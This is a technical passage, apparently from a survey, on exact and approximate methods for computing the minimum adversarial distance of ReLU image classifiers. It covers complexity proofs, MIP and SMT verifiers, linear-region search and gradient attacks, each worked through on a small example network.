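If only the first unit is active, the label changes once x1 + x2 reaches 4. The nearest point where this happens is (2, 2).

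If both units are active, a label change needs 3·x1 − x2 ≥ 6. Within distance ε, the largest value of 3·x1 − x2 is 3ε + ε = 4ε, at the corner (ε, −ε), so ε must be at least 1.5. At (1.5, −1.5) the units have inputs z1 = 1 and z2 = 2, so both are active, as assumed.

If only the second unit is active, the label can change only if x1 − x2 ≥ 3.5. The first unit is inactive only if x1 + x2 ≤ −1, which rules out the point (1.75, −1.75) even though it satisfies the first inequality. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 2·x2 ≤ −4.5, so x2 ≤ −2.25 and the distance is at least 2.25.

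If both are inactive, g is 5 everywhere and the label never changes.

The smallest of the three distances is 1.5, so ρ = 1.5 exactly. The point (3, 0) gave an upper bound of 3, which is twice the true distance.

### How quickly the patterns multiply

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an early exact method on networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network has 2^300 possible activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

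Many patterns may not occur at any input. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches state along a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Since 100 units have about 10^30 patterns, nearly all of them are impossible and an exact method can skip them. This saving disappears as the number of inputs grows. A single hidden layer can produce every pattern if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 inputs, this includes layers of up to 3,072 units.

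*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that lists only the regions that exist. The method starts with the regions created by the first hidden layer. Within each region, the inputs to the second layer are linear, so the second layer's units cut the region along flat boundaries. The method continues layer by layer, discarding empty pieces. For d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer) with up to n units each, the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d), times a factor polynomial in the size of the network's description.

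They also prove that this is close to the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Even with a single hidden layer, the exponent must grow in proportion to d.

### The proof of NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues considered the general problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. They argued that this problem is NP-complete. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time.

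The proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause with the three values p, q and r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

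This expression is 0 if all three values are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

The difficulty is that a network accepts fractions as inputs. If every input is 1/2, each clause contains three values of 1/2, their sum is 1.5, and the expression for the clause is 1. The output is then n for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies. Katz and colleagues added units that were meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units let through every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with the expression

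ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be 0 for each input excludes all fractions.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the satisfying input as the certificate, without showing that its numbers can be short enough for one. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, because a suitable input can be found from it by solving one linear program. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that researchers have been proving versions of this argument for a decade, though they all follow from a theorem about linear arithmetic that Sontag published in 1985.

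Robustness involves only one kind of constraint, a label change within ε, but a network in Wurm's paper shows that this special case is no easier than the general problem. For a formula with m clauses, the network's output M equals the number of satisfied clauses when all inputs are 0 or 1. Rounding the values of any other input to 0 or 1 never lowers M. When every input is 1/2, M is 0.

We can define a classifier that outputs A when m − 1/2 − M is positive and B when it is negative, and measure ρ from the point where every input is 1/2. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the matching input has M = m, so the classifier outputs B at an L-infinity distance of 1/2. If no assignment satisfies it, M is at most m − 1 everywhere and the classifier always outputs A. Deciding whether ρ is at most 1/2 is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

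### Approximating the distance is hard too

For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms can guarantee an answer within, say, a factor of two of the best one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* whether this is possible for ρ. They measured distance with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs.

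Weng and colleagues started from the set-cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. In the simplest version of their network, each set is an input that can be 0 or 1, and the label changes only when the chosen sets cover every element. The smallest L1 change from all zeros that alters the label is therefore the smallest number of sets that cover every element. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n unless P = NP, where n is the number of elements and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Weng and colleagues extended the construction to real-valued inputs and obtained the same factor for ρ, with n as the number of hidden units. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, ln n is about 9.2, so the factor is already large.

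The same barrier applies to lower bounds, because if an algorithm always gave a lower bound of at least ρ/α, multiplying that bound by α would give an upper bound of at most α·ρ.

Wurm's network also shows that even approximating ρ is hard. In the classifier above, ρ is either at most 1/2 or infinite, so an approximation within any finite factor would reveal whether the formula has a solution. The argument also works when ρ is always finite. Adding one unit can make the label change once the first input exceeds some huge number R, and then ρ is either at most 1/2 or roughly R. Since R can be as large as we like, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate ρ within a constant factor for all networks unless P = NP.

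An evaluator might instead fix ε and try to approximate how far the scores can move within that distance. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), approximating the worst-case output to within an additive error below 1/4 is also NP-hard when a network only four units wide runs repeatedly on its own output.

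Tolerating a few adversarial examples does not make an exact answer easy to compute either. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether the proportion of adversarial examples in a ball is below a given threshold is PP-complete, and the class PP contains NP.

### What worst-case hardness means for a trained network

All these results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard. They also describe how running time grows with network size, so we can't use them to predict how long the computation will take on a network with 300 units.

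The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and training doesn't normally produce such networks. But Sälzer and Lange ruled out several simple properties that might have made real networks easy. The general constraint problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

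Adding random noise to the weights doesn't generally remove the hard cases either. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian, who added a small random perturbation to every weight and constant of a network. Under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the perturbed networks. However, the result allows the worst network to be chosen before the noise is added, and trained networks aren't made by encoding a logic puzzle and adding noise.

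Sälzer and Lange also prove a result that is more useful in practice. The problem can be solved in polynomial time, no matter how many inputs there are, if the number of ReLU units stays below some fixed limit. Units that can't change state within the distance being considered don't count towards this limit, because they are linear there. In the small network, z1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8 for all inputs within 0.4 of (0, 0), and z2 lies between −1.8 and −0.2. The first unit is always active and the second always inactive, so one linear program is enough to solve the problem. At a distance of 1, both units can switch. The difficulty depends on the input and ε as well as the network, and small distances are usually easier.

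The theory also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks that run in limited-precision arithmetic, which probably makes it harder still. Most verifiers ignore rounding and treat the network as a function of real numbers.

### Solvers based on SMT

Practical exact methods try to avoid checking every pattern. One family uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic constraints. With a simple encoding of the network, an SMT solver may still try all 2^k patterns, so Katz and colleagues designed their solver, Reluplex, to delay these choices as long as possible.

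Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method starts with values that may violate some constraints and corrects the violations step by step. Reluplex also lets the output of a ReLU with input z differ temporarily from max{z, 0}, and corrects that in the same way. If repeated corrections don't make the two equal, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.

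Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. When Reluplex checked general safety properties of these networks, the number of nested splits stayed well below 300, so it never had to fix the state of every unit.

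They also checked the robustness of one network at five inputs. For one of these inputs, proving that the label does not change within ε = 0.01 took 6 seconds, and proving the same for ε = 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

### The mixed-integer encoding

The other main family uses mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. They also need two numbers l and u such that the unit's input z always lies between l and u in the region they search. If l is negative and u is positive, they replace the either-or condition with

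h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

In the inactive state, a = 0. The third line gives h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. In the active state, a = 1. The fourth line gives h ≤ z, so h equals z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0.

In the small network, we already know from the point (3, 0) that ρ is at most 3, so we only need to search within that distance. In that region, z1 lies between −5 and 7, so the last two lines for the first unit become h1 ≤ 7·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 5·(1 − a1).

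If l and u have the same sign, the unit can't switch and needs no whole-number variable. Tighter bounds therefore leave fewer choices for the solver to search by branch and bound, which splits the problem and discards parts that cannot contain the answer. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate quick, rough bounds for every unit, then use a slower method to tighten them only for units that might still switch. On one MNIST network this took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 7.8 seconds when they used the slower method from the start. The average rose to 58 seconds when they calculated the bounds over all valid images instead of only those near the image being tested.

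They also rule out any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, since the classifier can never predict it.

### Minimising directly or searching over ε

Tjeng and colleagues can minimise the distance, so that one run gives ρ and the nearest adversarial example. They can also fix ε and check whether the label changes anywhere within that distance.

Binary search uses yes-or-no answers to narrow down the distance ρ. In the small network, the answer is "no" for ε = 1 and "yes" for ε = 2, so ρ lies between 1 and 2. Each question about the midpoint halves the interval. Starting from the interval between 0 and 3, ten questions narrow it to a width of 3/1024, or about 0.003. For one of the aircraft inputs, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so ρ lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

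Direct minimisation gives the exact value in one run, but its bounds on the units must hold throughout a search region large enough to contain an adversarial example, and more units can switch in a large region. Checking for adversarial examples within a small ε allows tighter bounds and may be much easier. However, binary search checks values closer and closer to ρ, which Bosman and colleagues found to be the hardest. If the solver runs out of time during binary search, the evaluator still has the interval from the earlier checks.

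The choice also depends on the statistic. Estimating the adversarial frequency at one fixed ε requires only checking whether ρ ≤ ε for each input. Estimating the adversarial severity requires the value of ρ, but only for inputs where ρ ≤ ε.

### Which networks the early solvers could handle

On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues computed minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than the published times for Reluplex. They then asked the yes-or-no question for test images at a fixed ε, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Their results below are for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Certified training" minimises a provable bound on the network's worst-case loss.

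| Network and training | ReLU units | Units that might switch (mean) | Mean time per image | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 0% |
| Fully connected, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |

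The number of units that might switch explains the running time much better than the total number of units does. The network with 500 units took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, and the two small convolutional networks differ in time by a factor of 39 despite having the same architecture. In the large network, fewer than 1% of the units could change state near a typical image, so the solver's running time was far below the worst case. The number of classes the solver could rule out in advance also mattered, averaging nearly seven for the large network and zero for the one with 500 units.

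For the two networks without undecided images, the result is the exact robust accuracy on the test set, which an attack could not have provided. For example, a standard attack on the small certified network found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images (counting those the network already misclassified), while the exact figure is 4.38%.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLU units and classified CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 8/255, the solver took 15 seconds per image on average and left only 0.31% of the images undecided. But this network mislabelled 73% of the test images even without perturbation, so the result does not show that the solver could verify accurate networks of the same size. Complete verifiers have improved since then, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million units remain a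 challenge.

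## Searching only the linear region around the input

Bastani and colleagues consider only the combination of active and inactive units that occurs at the original input. A single linear program then finds the nearest adversarial example with that combination. A nearer one may exist with a different combination, so the distance is an upper bound on ρ.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Run the network on the original input. Record which units are active and which label has the second-highest score (the runner-up).
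2. In every either-or condition, keep the half that holds at the original input and delete the other half.
3. Require the runner-up's score to be at least as high as every other class's score.
4. Find the smallest ε for which some input within L-infinity distance ε of the original satisfies all these constraints.

For a ReLU with input z and output h, the rule in step 2 is

if z ≤ 0 at the original input, require z ≤ 0 and h = 0

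if z > 0 at the original input, require z ≥ 0 and h = z.

The paper's displayed formula swaps the two outputs, setting h = z for an inactive unit and h = 0 for an active one. This is evidently a slip, since the paper encodes a ReLU correctly elsewhere. On the small network, the swapped rule would give a margin of 7 at (0, 0) instead of 4 and would find no label change.

The inputs that satisfy the recorded conditions form the linear region of the original input. The scores are linear there, and the region is convex, which means a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Bastani and colleagues call their method a convex restriction because it restricts the search to a convex set. They chose this set because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks, which suggested that the linear region was a good place to search.

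At the point (0, 0) of the small network, where only the first unit is active, the linear program is to minimise ε subject to

x1 + x2 + 1 ≥ 0

x1 − x2 − 1 ≤ 0

4 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0

−ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε.

The solution is (2, 2), at a distance of 2.0. The second line rules out the true nearest label change, which is at a distance of 1.5, so the algorithm overestimates ρ by a third.

### Adding constraints only when they matter

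Every ReLU adds an inequality to the linear program, but most of these inequalities don't affect the answer. Bastani and colleagues first solve the program with only its equations. They then add any inequalities the solution violates and solve again, repeating until it violates none.

The procedure gives the same distance as the full program. Leaving out constraints can't raise the smallest ε, so an optimal solution to the reduced program that satisfies every constraint is also optimal for the full program. In the worst case, the procedure adds all the inequalities.

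If we include the distance limits from the start on the small network, the first solution is (0, 0) itself, which violates only the requirement that the label change. Adding that requirement gives (2, 2), which also satisfies the two inequalities for the region, so we never need to add them.

For an MNIST network, this shortcut reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. Processing all 10,000 test images one after another would take a little over four hours instead of about two weeks.

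### The runner-up label and whole pixels

Bastani and colleagues search only for the runner-up label, so a ten-class problem needs one linear program instead of nine. But the runner-up isn't always the nearest label. Suppose its score is 2 below the top score and the gap closes by 1 per unit of distance, while a third class is 3 below and its gap closes by 3 per unit. The third class reaches the top score at a distance of 1, before the runner-up reaches it at a distance of 2.

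The linear program's solution usually lies exactly where two labels' scores tie, and it can contain fractional pixel values. MNIST images have whole-number pixels, and rounding the solution to match often restores the original label. When Bastani and colleagues generate images for further training, they therefore require the new label's score to exceed every other score by α = 3.0.

Requiring a lead pushes the adversarial example further from the input. On the small network, a required lead of 1 would move the solution from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2.5). An evaluator who wants the tightest bound on ρ should therefore require the smallest lead that allows for rounding.

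### When the answer is exact

Restricting the search to one region, choosing one label and requiring a lead all remove candidates without adding false ones. The resulting distance can therefore be too large but never too small. It is exact if one of the nearest label changes satisfies all three restrictions.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give a quick test that can sometimes prove the answer is exact. The region's walls are the flat surfaces on which a unit switches state. If the nearest label change under the region's linear formula is no further away than the nearest wall, it must be the true nearest label change, because every closer point lies inside the region. The test must include every other label, not only the runner-up. If the nearest wall is closer, its distance is a lower bound on ρ.

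In the L-infinity norm, the distance from a point to the surface where a linear function equals 0 is the function's absolute value at the point, divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. At (0, 0), the inputs to the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to 2, so both walls are 0.5 away. The margin is 4 and falls by 1 for each unit increase in x1 or x2, so the formula gives a distance of 4/2 = 2 to the label change. The test fails, showing only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 2.

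Searching only the region can give the exact ρ even if the test fails. From the point (0.5, 1), the nearest wall is 0.75 away and the region's nearest label change is 1.25 away. No label change in the other regions is closer than 1.375, so ρ is 1.25. The region is narrow in one direction but extends far enough in another to contain the nearest label change.

On real networks, the test rarely succeeds without special training. For L2 distances on MNIST, Croce and colleagues could prove that the answer was exact for 0.02% of test images on two conventionally trained, fully connected networks, and for none on a convolutional network. They then trained networks to keep both the walls and the label changes far from the training images. This raised the share to about 95% or more for two fully connected traffic-sign networks, but it stayed at or below 0.2% on MNIST and at zero for the convolutional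 traffic-sign network.

### When the region contains no adversarial example

If the linear region around the input lies entirely within one class, the linear program has no solution and the estimate of ρ is infinite. In the small network, both units are inactive at (−2, 0), and the margin is 5 throughout the linear region containing that point. The algorithm finds no adversarial example there, although the label changes at (0.75, −2.75), which is 2.75 away.

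The estimators treat such an input as robust, although the search has given no information about its ρ. An evaluator should therefore report how often the program had no solution.

It's unclear how common this is. Croce and Hein write in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) that a region typically contains an adversarial example for at least one class, but an algorithm that tries only one class could miss it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which trained networks became flat near the data and the boundaries between regions concentrated near where the label changes. In such a network, the region around an input could easily end just before the label changes.

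### Experiments on MNIST

Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithm with a budget of ε = 20 on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, after replacing its activation functions with ReLUs. They compared it with an earlier method based on L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. The earlier method minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the target label, and tries different weights. Both methods targeted the runner-up label and took about the same time.

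L-BFGS found adversarial examples within the budget for 1.32% of the test images, and the linear program found them for 7.15%. Neither method can overstate the frequency, so the higher figure must be closer to the true frequency. The experiment doesn't show how close, because there was no exact solver to compare with.

The severities were 11.9 pixels for L-BFGS and 12.4 for the linear program. These don't show which method finds closer examples, because they are averages over different images, about 132 for L-BFGS and 715 for the linear program.

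Bastani and colleagues also tried a single gradient step that changes pixels by 20. It produced an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test images, so an evaluator who relied on it would have considered LeNet almost perfectly robust.

### Overfitting to one attack

Bastani and colleagues then generated adversarial examples for as many training images as they could, added these to the training set with the correct labels, and continued training at a reduced learning rate. They did this separately with each method, for one or two rounds, and measured every resulting network with both methods.

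| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on linear-program examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% |
| Trained on linear-program examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

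Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. The network had learned to resist the examples that L-BFGS finds but remained vulnerable to most of the others. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to one attack, and criticise earlier studies for measuring robustness with the same method that produced the training examples.

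The two methods also give different answers about which network is best after two rounds. The network trained on L-BFGS examples does better when measured with L-BFGS, at 0.99% against 1.12%, but by only 13 images in 10,000. The other network does better by 194 images when measured with the linear program, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

The same criticism applies, more weakly, to the network trained on linear-program examples. Its frequency fell by 30% when measured with the linear program but by only 15% when measured with L-BFGS. The network improved on both measures, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A third method that wasn't used to train either network would have been a fairer test.

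### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Bastani and colleagues also tested a larger network, a 23-layer "network-in-network" that classifies 91.31% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Solving the linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor, so 10,000 images would take roughly 28 to 42 hours.

The estimated frequency at ε = 20 was 61.5%, with a severity of 2.82 pixels. The true frequency may be higher, because the search covered only one region and one label for each image.

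One round of training on the algorithm's own examples lowered the frequency only to 59.6%. The severity improved more, to 3.88 pixels, while accuracy fell to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that making such a network substantially more robust would require new techniques.

### Working outwards through neighbouring regions

Searching more regions is the obvious way to improve the upper bound. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing the recorded state of one unit gives the region on the other side of that unit's wall. On the small network, switching the second unit to active leads directly to the true nearest label change at 1.5.

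To prove that 1.5 is the exact distance, a search must also cover every other region that comes closer than 1.5 to the original input. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that does this by working outwards. It keeps a list of the walls and label changes it has found, sorted by distance from the input. If the nearest item is a wall, GeoCert crosses it and adds the walls and label changes of the region behind it. If the nearest item is a label change, GeoCert stops, because it has already searched everything closer.

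Starting from (0, 0), the list contains two walls at distance 0.5 and a label change at 2. Crossing one wall leads to the region where both units are inactive, which has no label change. Crossing the other leads to the region where both are active, which has a label change at 1.5. Both regions also have a wall at 1, and the fourth region, behind these walls, has its nearest label change at 2.25. The nearest item left on the list is then the label change at 1.5, so the exact distance from (0, 0) to a label change is 1.5.

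The distance to the nearest item on the list is always a lower bound on ρ. In this example, the bound rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 1.5. An evaluator who stops early therefore still has a proven safe distance, which a search of one region doesn't normally provide.

The running time depends on how many regions lie within distance ρ. Jordan and colleagues tested two networks with 40 and 70 hidden units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. For L-infinity distances, GeoCert took an average of 4.0 and 1.3 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming found the same exact distances in 0.7 and 0.9 seconds.

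On a network with 60 hidden units and with a time limit of five minutes, GeoCert proved larger safe distances than mixed-integer programming on every image. However, the comparison tested mixed-integer programming only at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and so on, doubling each time, so a solver that could prove a distance of 1.9 would have been recorded as proving only 1. GeoCert also started from another method's lower bound, which it raised by 3% to 28% on the five images the paper lists.

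Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the work with LayerCert, an algorithm that treats the layers separately. The first layer divides the inputs into large pieces, and later layers subdivide each piece. If a quick calculation shows that a large piece contains no label change, LayerCert can discard it without examining its subdivisions.

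On a network with three layers of 20 units, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 linear programs per image and took 212 seconds. The fastest version of LayerCert needed 613 programs and 23 seconds. But with three layers of 50 units, every version of both algorithms exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one image. This kind of exact search is therefore practical only for networks far smaller than those Bastani and colleagues tested with one region per image.

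### Sampling regions at random

Croce and Hein look only for a better upper bound and do not attempt the proof. They start with an adversarial example from a fast attack, then choose random points around the best examples so far. For each point, they find the nearest label change in that point's linear region and keep the result if it is closer to the original input than the current best.

The search doesn't simply move to a neighbouring region, because the best point in a region usually lies where many boundaries meet. The number of regions that touch such a point can grow exponentially with the number of boundaries, and all of them might contain only worse examples.

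Their standard settings check up to 1,531 regions per image. On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, the search found the true minimum L2 distance for all 50 test images, which they could confirm only with an exact solver. The search took about 2 seconds per image on one network and less than 0.5 on the other, whereas their own implementation of the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

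The search can also stop too early. On a larger, adversarially trained network, Croce and Hein repeated the search for 79 images on which another attack had found clearly closer adversarial examples. The second run shortened the distance by about 5% on average and by almost 45% for one image. The seventh run still found improvements.

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) moved the calculations to graphics processors and handled networks with up to 2.9 million units. They solved each region's problem approximately, then ran the network on the result to check that the label had changed. This check makes the upper bounds valid even though the solver is imprecise.

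The largest gain was on an MNIST network adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations. At an L2 budget of 2.0, the best gradient-based attack left a robust accuracy of 53.6%, but the region search reduced it to 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches gave similar results, and the region search was up to 1.4 percentage points worse than the best attack. These comparisons don't show how much the extra regions contribute, because none of the competing attacks searches only one region. On one traffic-sign network, searching about 15 regions gave almost the same distances as the full search.

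The CIFAR-10 search took 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 images, or 18 minutes per image. It used three starting points and up to 400 regions for each. The most thorough version of the strongest competing attack took 55 hours. The extra time seems worthwhile for checking a network whose apparent robustness might be misleading, but it's hard to justify for every evaluation.

### Walking from region to region

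Following one path from region to region takes less computation. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, fix a budget and try to raise another label's score as far as possible above the original label's. They solve a linear program for the best point in the current region, step slightly past it in the same direction, and repeat in the next region. When they find no improvement in a region, they restart from another point.

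The walk was tested on 50 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 500 units, with changes limited to a total size (L1 norm) of 5. After an hour per image, the walk's score difference was at least 1% better than a commercial mixed-integer solver's on 68% of the images, and the solver's was better by that much on 30%. On five images, only the walk found an adversarial example. The walk helps to decide whether ρ is within a budget, but it is less useful for estimating severity because it doesn't minimise the distance.

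In a follow-up, also in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of step. The slowest searches every region that touches the current point, a faster one solves a linear program for one region, and the fastest follows the gradient without solving a linear program. The slowest step makes at least as much progress from the same point, but it allows fewer steps in the same time. On larger networks, the linear-program walk did better than the wider search, and on still larger ones, gradient steps did better than both. These networks had random, untrained weights, so the sizes at which the ranking changes may differ for trained classifiers.

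## Upper bounds from adversarial attacks

The gradient shows how a small change to each number in the input would affect the network's scores. Calculating it takes roughly as long as running the network a few times. Gradient attacks use it to push an input towards a different label without solving a linear program for each region. They therefore work on very large networks, and most published robustness figures come from them.

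An adversarial example at distance d shows that ρ is at most d, and anyone can check this by running the network on the example, no matter how the attack found it. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound on ρ, because it tests only a few of the possible changes.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the search. It compared attacks with and without a cap on the change to any single pixel value. An exact search could never succeed more often with the cap, because the cap only removes options, but in some settings the attacks did. When the researchers repeated the attack in one of these settings with five random seeds on 700 ImageNet images, the gap narrowed, so the attack without the cap had probably not searched enough.

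### Attacks with a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack looks for a label change within distance ε and reports whether it found one. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the original label. PGD starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

x_new = clip( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) ).

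Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. For L-infinity distances, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so every number in the input moves up or down by η unless its gradient is 0. If a number is then more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to within that distance.

In the small network, raising the loss means lowering the margin g. Near (0, 0), only the first unit is active and g = 4 − x1 − x2, so PGD increases both inputs equally. With ε = 1.6 and steps of 0.4, it moves along the diagonal to (1.6, 1.6), where g is still 0.8, and finds no adversarial example. But (1.6, −1.6), which is also within ε, is an adversarial example, with g = −0.4.

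More steps would not help. The second unit's input is −1 everywhere on the diagonal, so the gradient there never reflects that this unit could lower the margin. For any ε, the attack from (0, 0) ends at (ε, ε), where the label changes only once ε reaches 2. The attack's best upper bound is therefore 2.0, although ρ is 1.5.

PGD succeeds from a different starting point. At (0.8, −0.8) both units are active and g = 6 − 3·x1 + x2, so PGD increases x1 and decreases x2. It reaches (1.6, −1.6) in two steps. If we lower the budget and repeat the attack from the same point, it still succeeds down to ε = 1.5, where it ends at (1.5, −1.5).

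Evaluators don't know in advance which start will work, so they often try several at random. For ε = 1.6, PGD reaches (1.6, −1.6) only from starts with x1 − x2 > 1, which make up about 24% of the square. From the others, it either ends at (1.6, 1.6) or, if both units are inactive, doesn't move because the gradient is 0. With five random starts, PGD would find the adversarial example about 74% of the time.

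### Attacks that minimise the distance

A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest adversarial example it can find and returns the distance. DeepFool, an early example, treats the margin as a linear function and steps to where that function would reach 0. For two classes and L-infinity distances, the step is

x_new = x − ( g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁ ) · sign(∇g(x)),

where ‖∇g(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the label has not changed after the step, DeepFool repeats the calculation at the new point.

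At (0, 0), g is 4 and the gradient's entries are −1 and −1, so DeepFool moves each input by 4/2 = 2 and arrives at (2, 2). Searching the linear region gives the same answer. At (0.8, −0.8), g is 2.8 and the entries are −3 and 1, so a single step of 2.8/4 = 0.7 in each input leads to (1.5, −1.5).

DeepFool stops at the first label change, even if a closer one exists. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps trying to reduce the distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, give its objective for a chosen target label as

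distance + c · max{ highest score of any other class − score of the target, 0 }.

The second term is a penalty that is zero once the target label has the highest score. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the distance. On the small network's diagonal, a change of size t gives an objective of t + c·(4 − 2t) until the label changes at t = 2. If c is below 1/2, moving along the diagonal increases the objective, so the attack stays at (0, 0). The attack therefore has to try several values of c.

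Some newer attacks avoid this constant by adjusting the budget as they run. Scionis and colleagues' version of PGD reduces the budget after each success, increases it after each failure, and keeps the closest adversarial example found so far.

An evaluator can also get a distance from a fixed-budget attack by repeating it for different values of ε, but this takes more computation. As with the exact methods, a yes-or-no search is enough for the frequency at a single ε. Severity requires distances, so a minimum-norm attack is suitable for it.

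### How far attack distances are from exact ones

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues compared the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with exact distances from Reluplex. For each of ten MNIST images, they tried to change the predicted label to each of the nine others, which gave 90 cases per network. The networks had fewer than 100 hidden units.

For a conventionally trained network, Reluplex found the exact L-infinity distance in 38 of the 90 cases, and these distances were on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's. For an adversarially trained network, it finished 81 cases, and the exact distances were again 11.6% shorter on average. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter, so the attack's distance was 43% or 67% too long.

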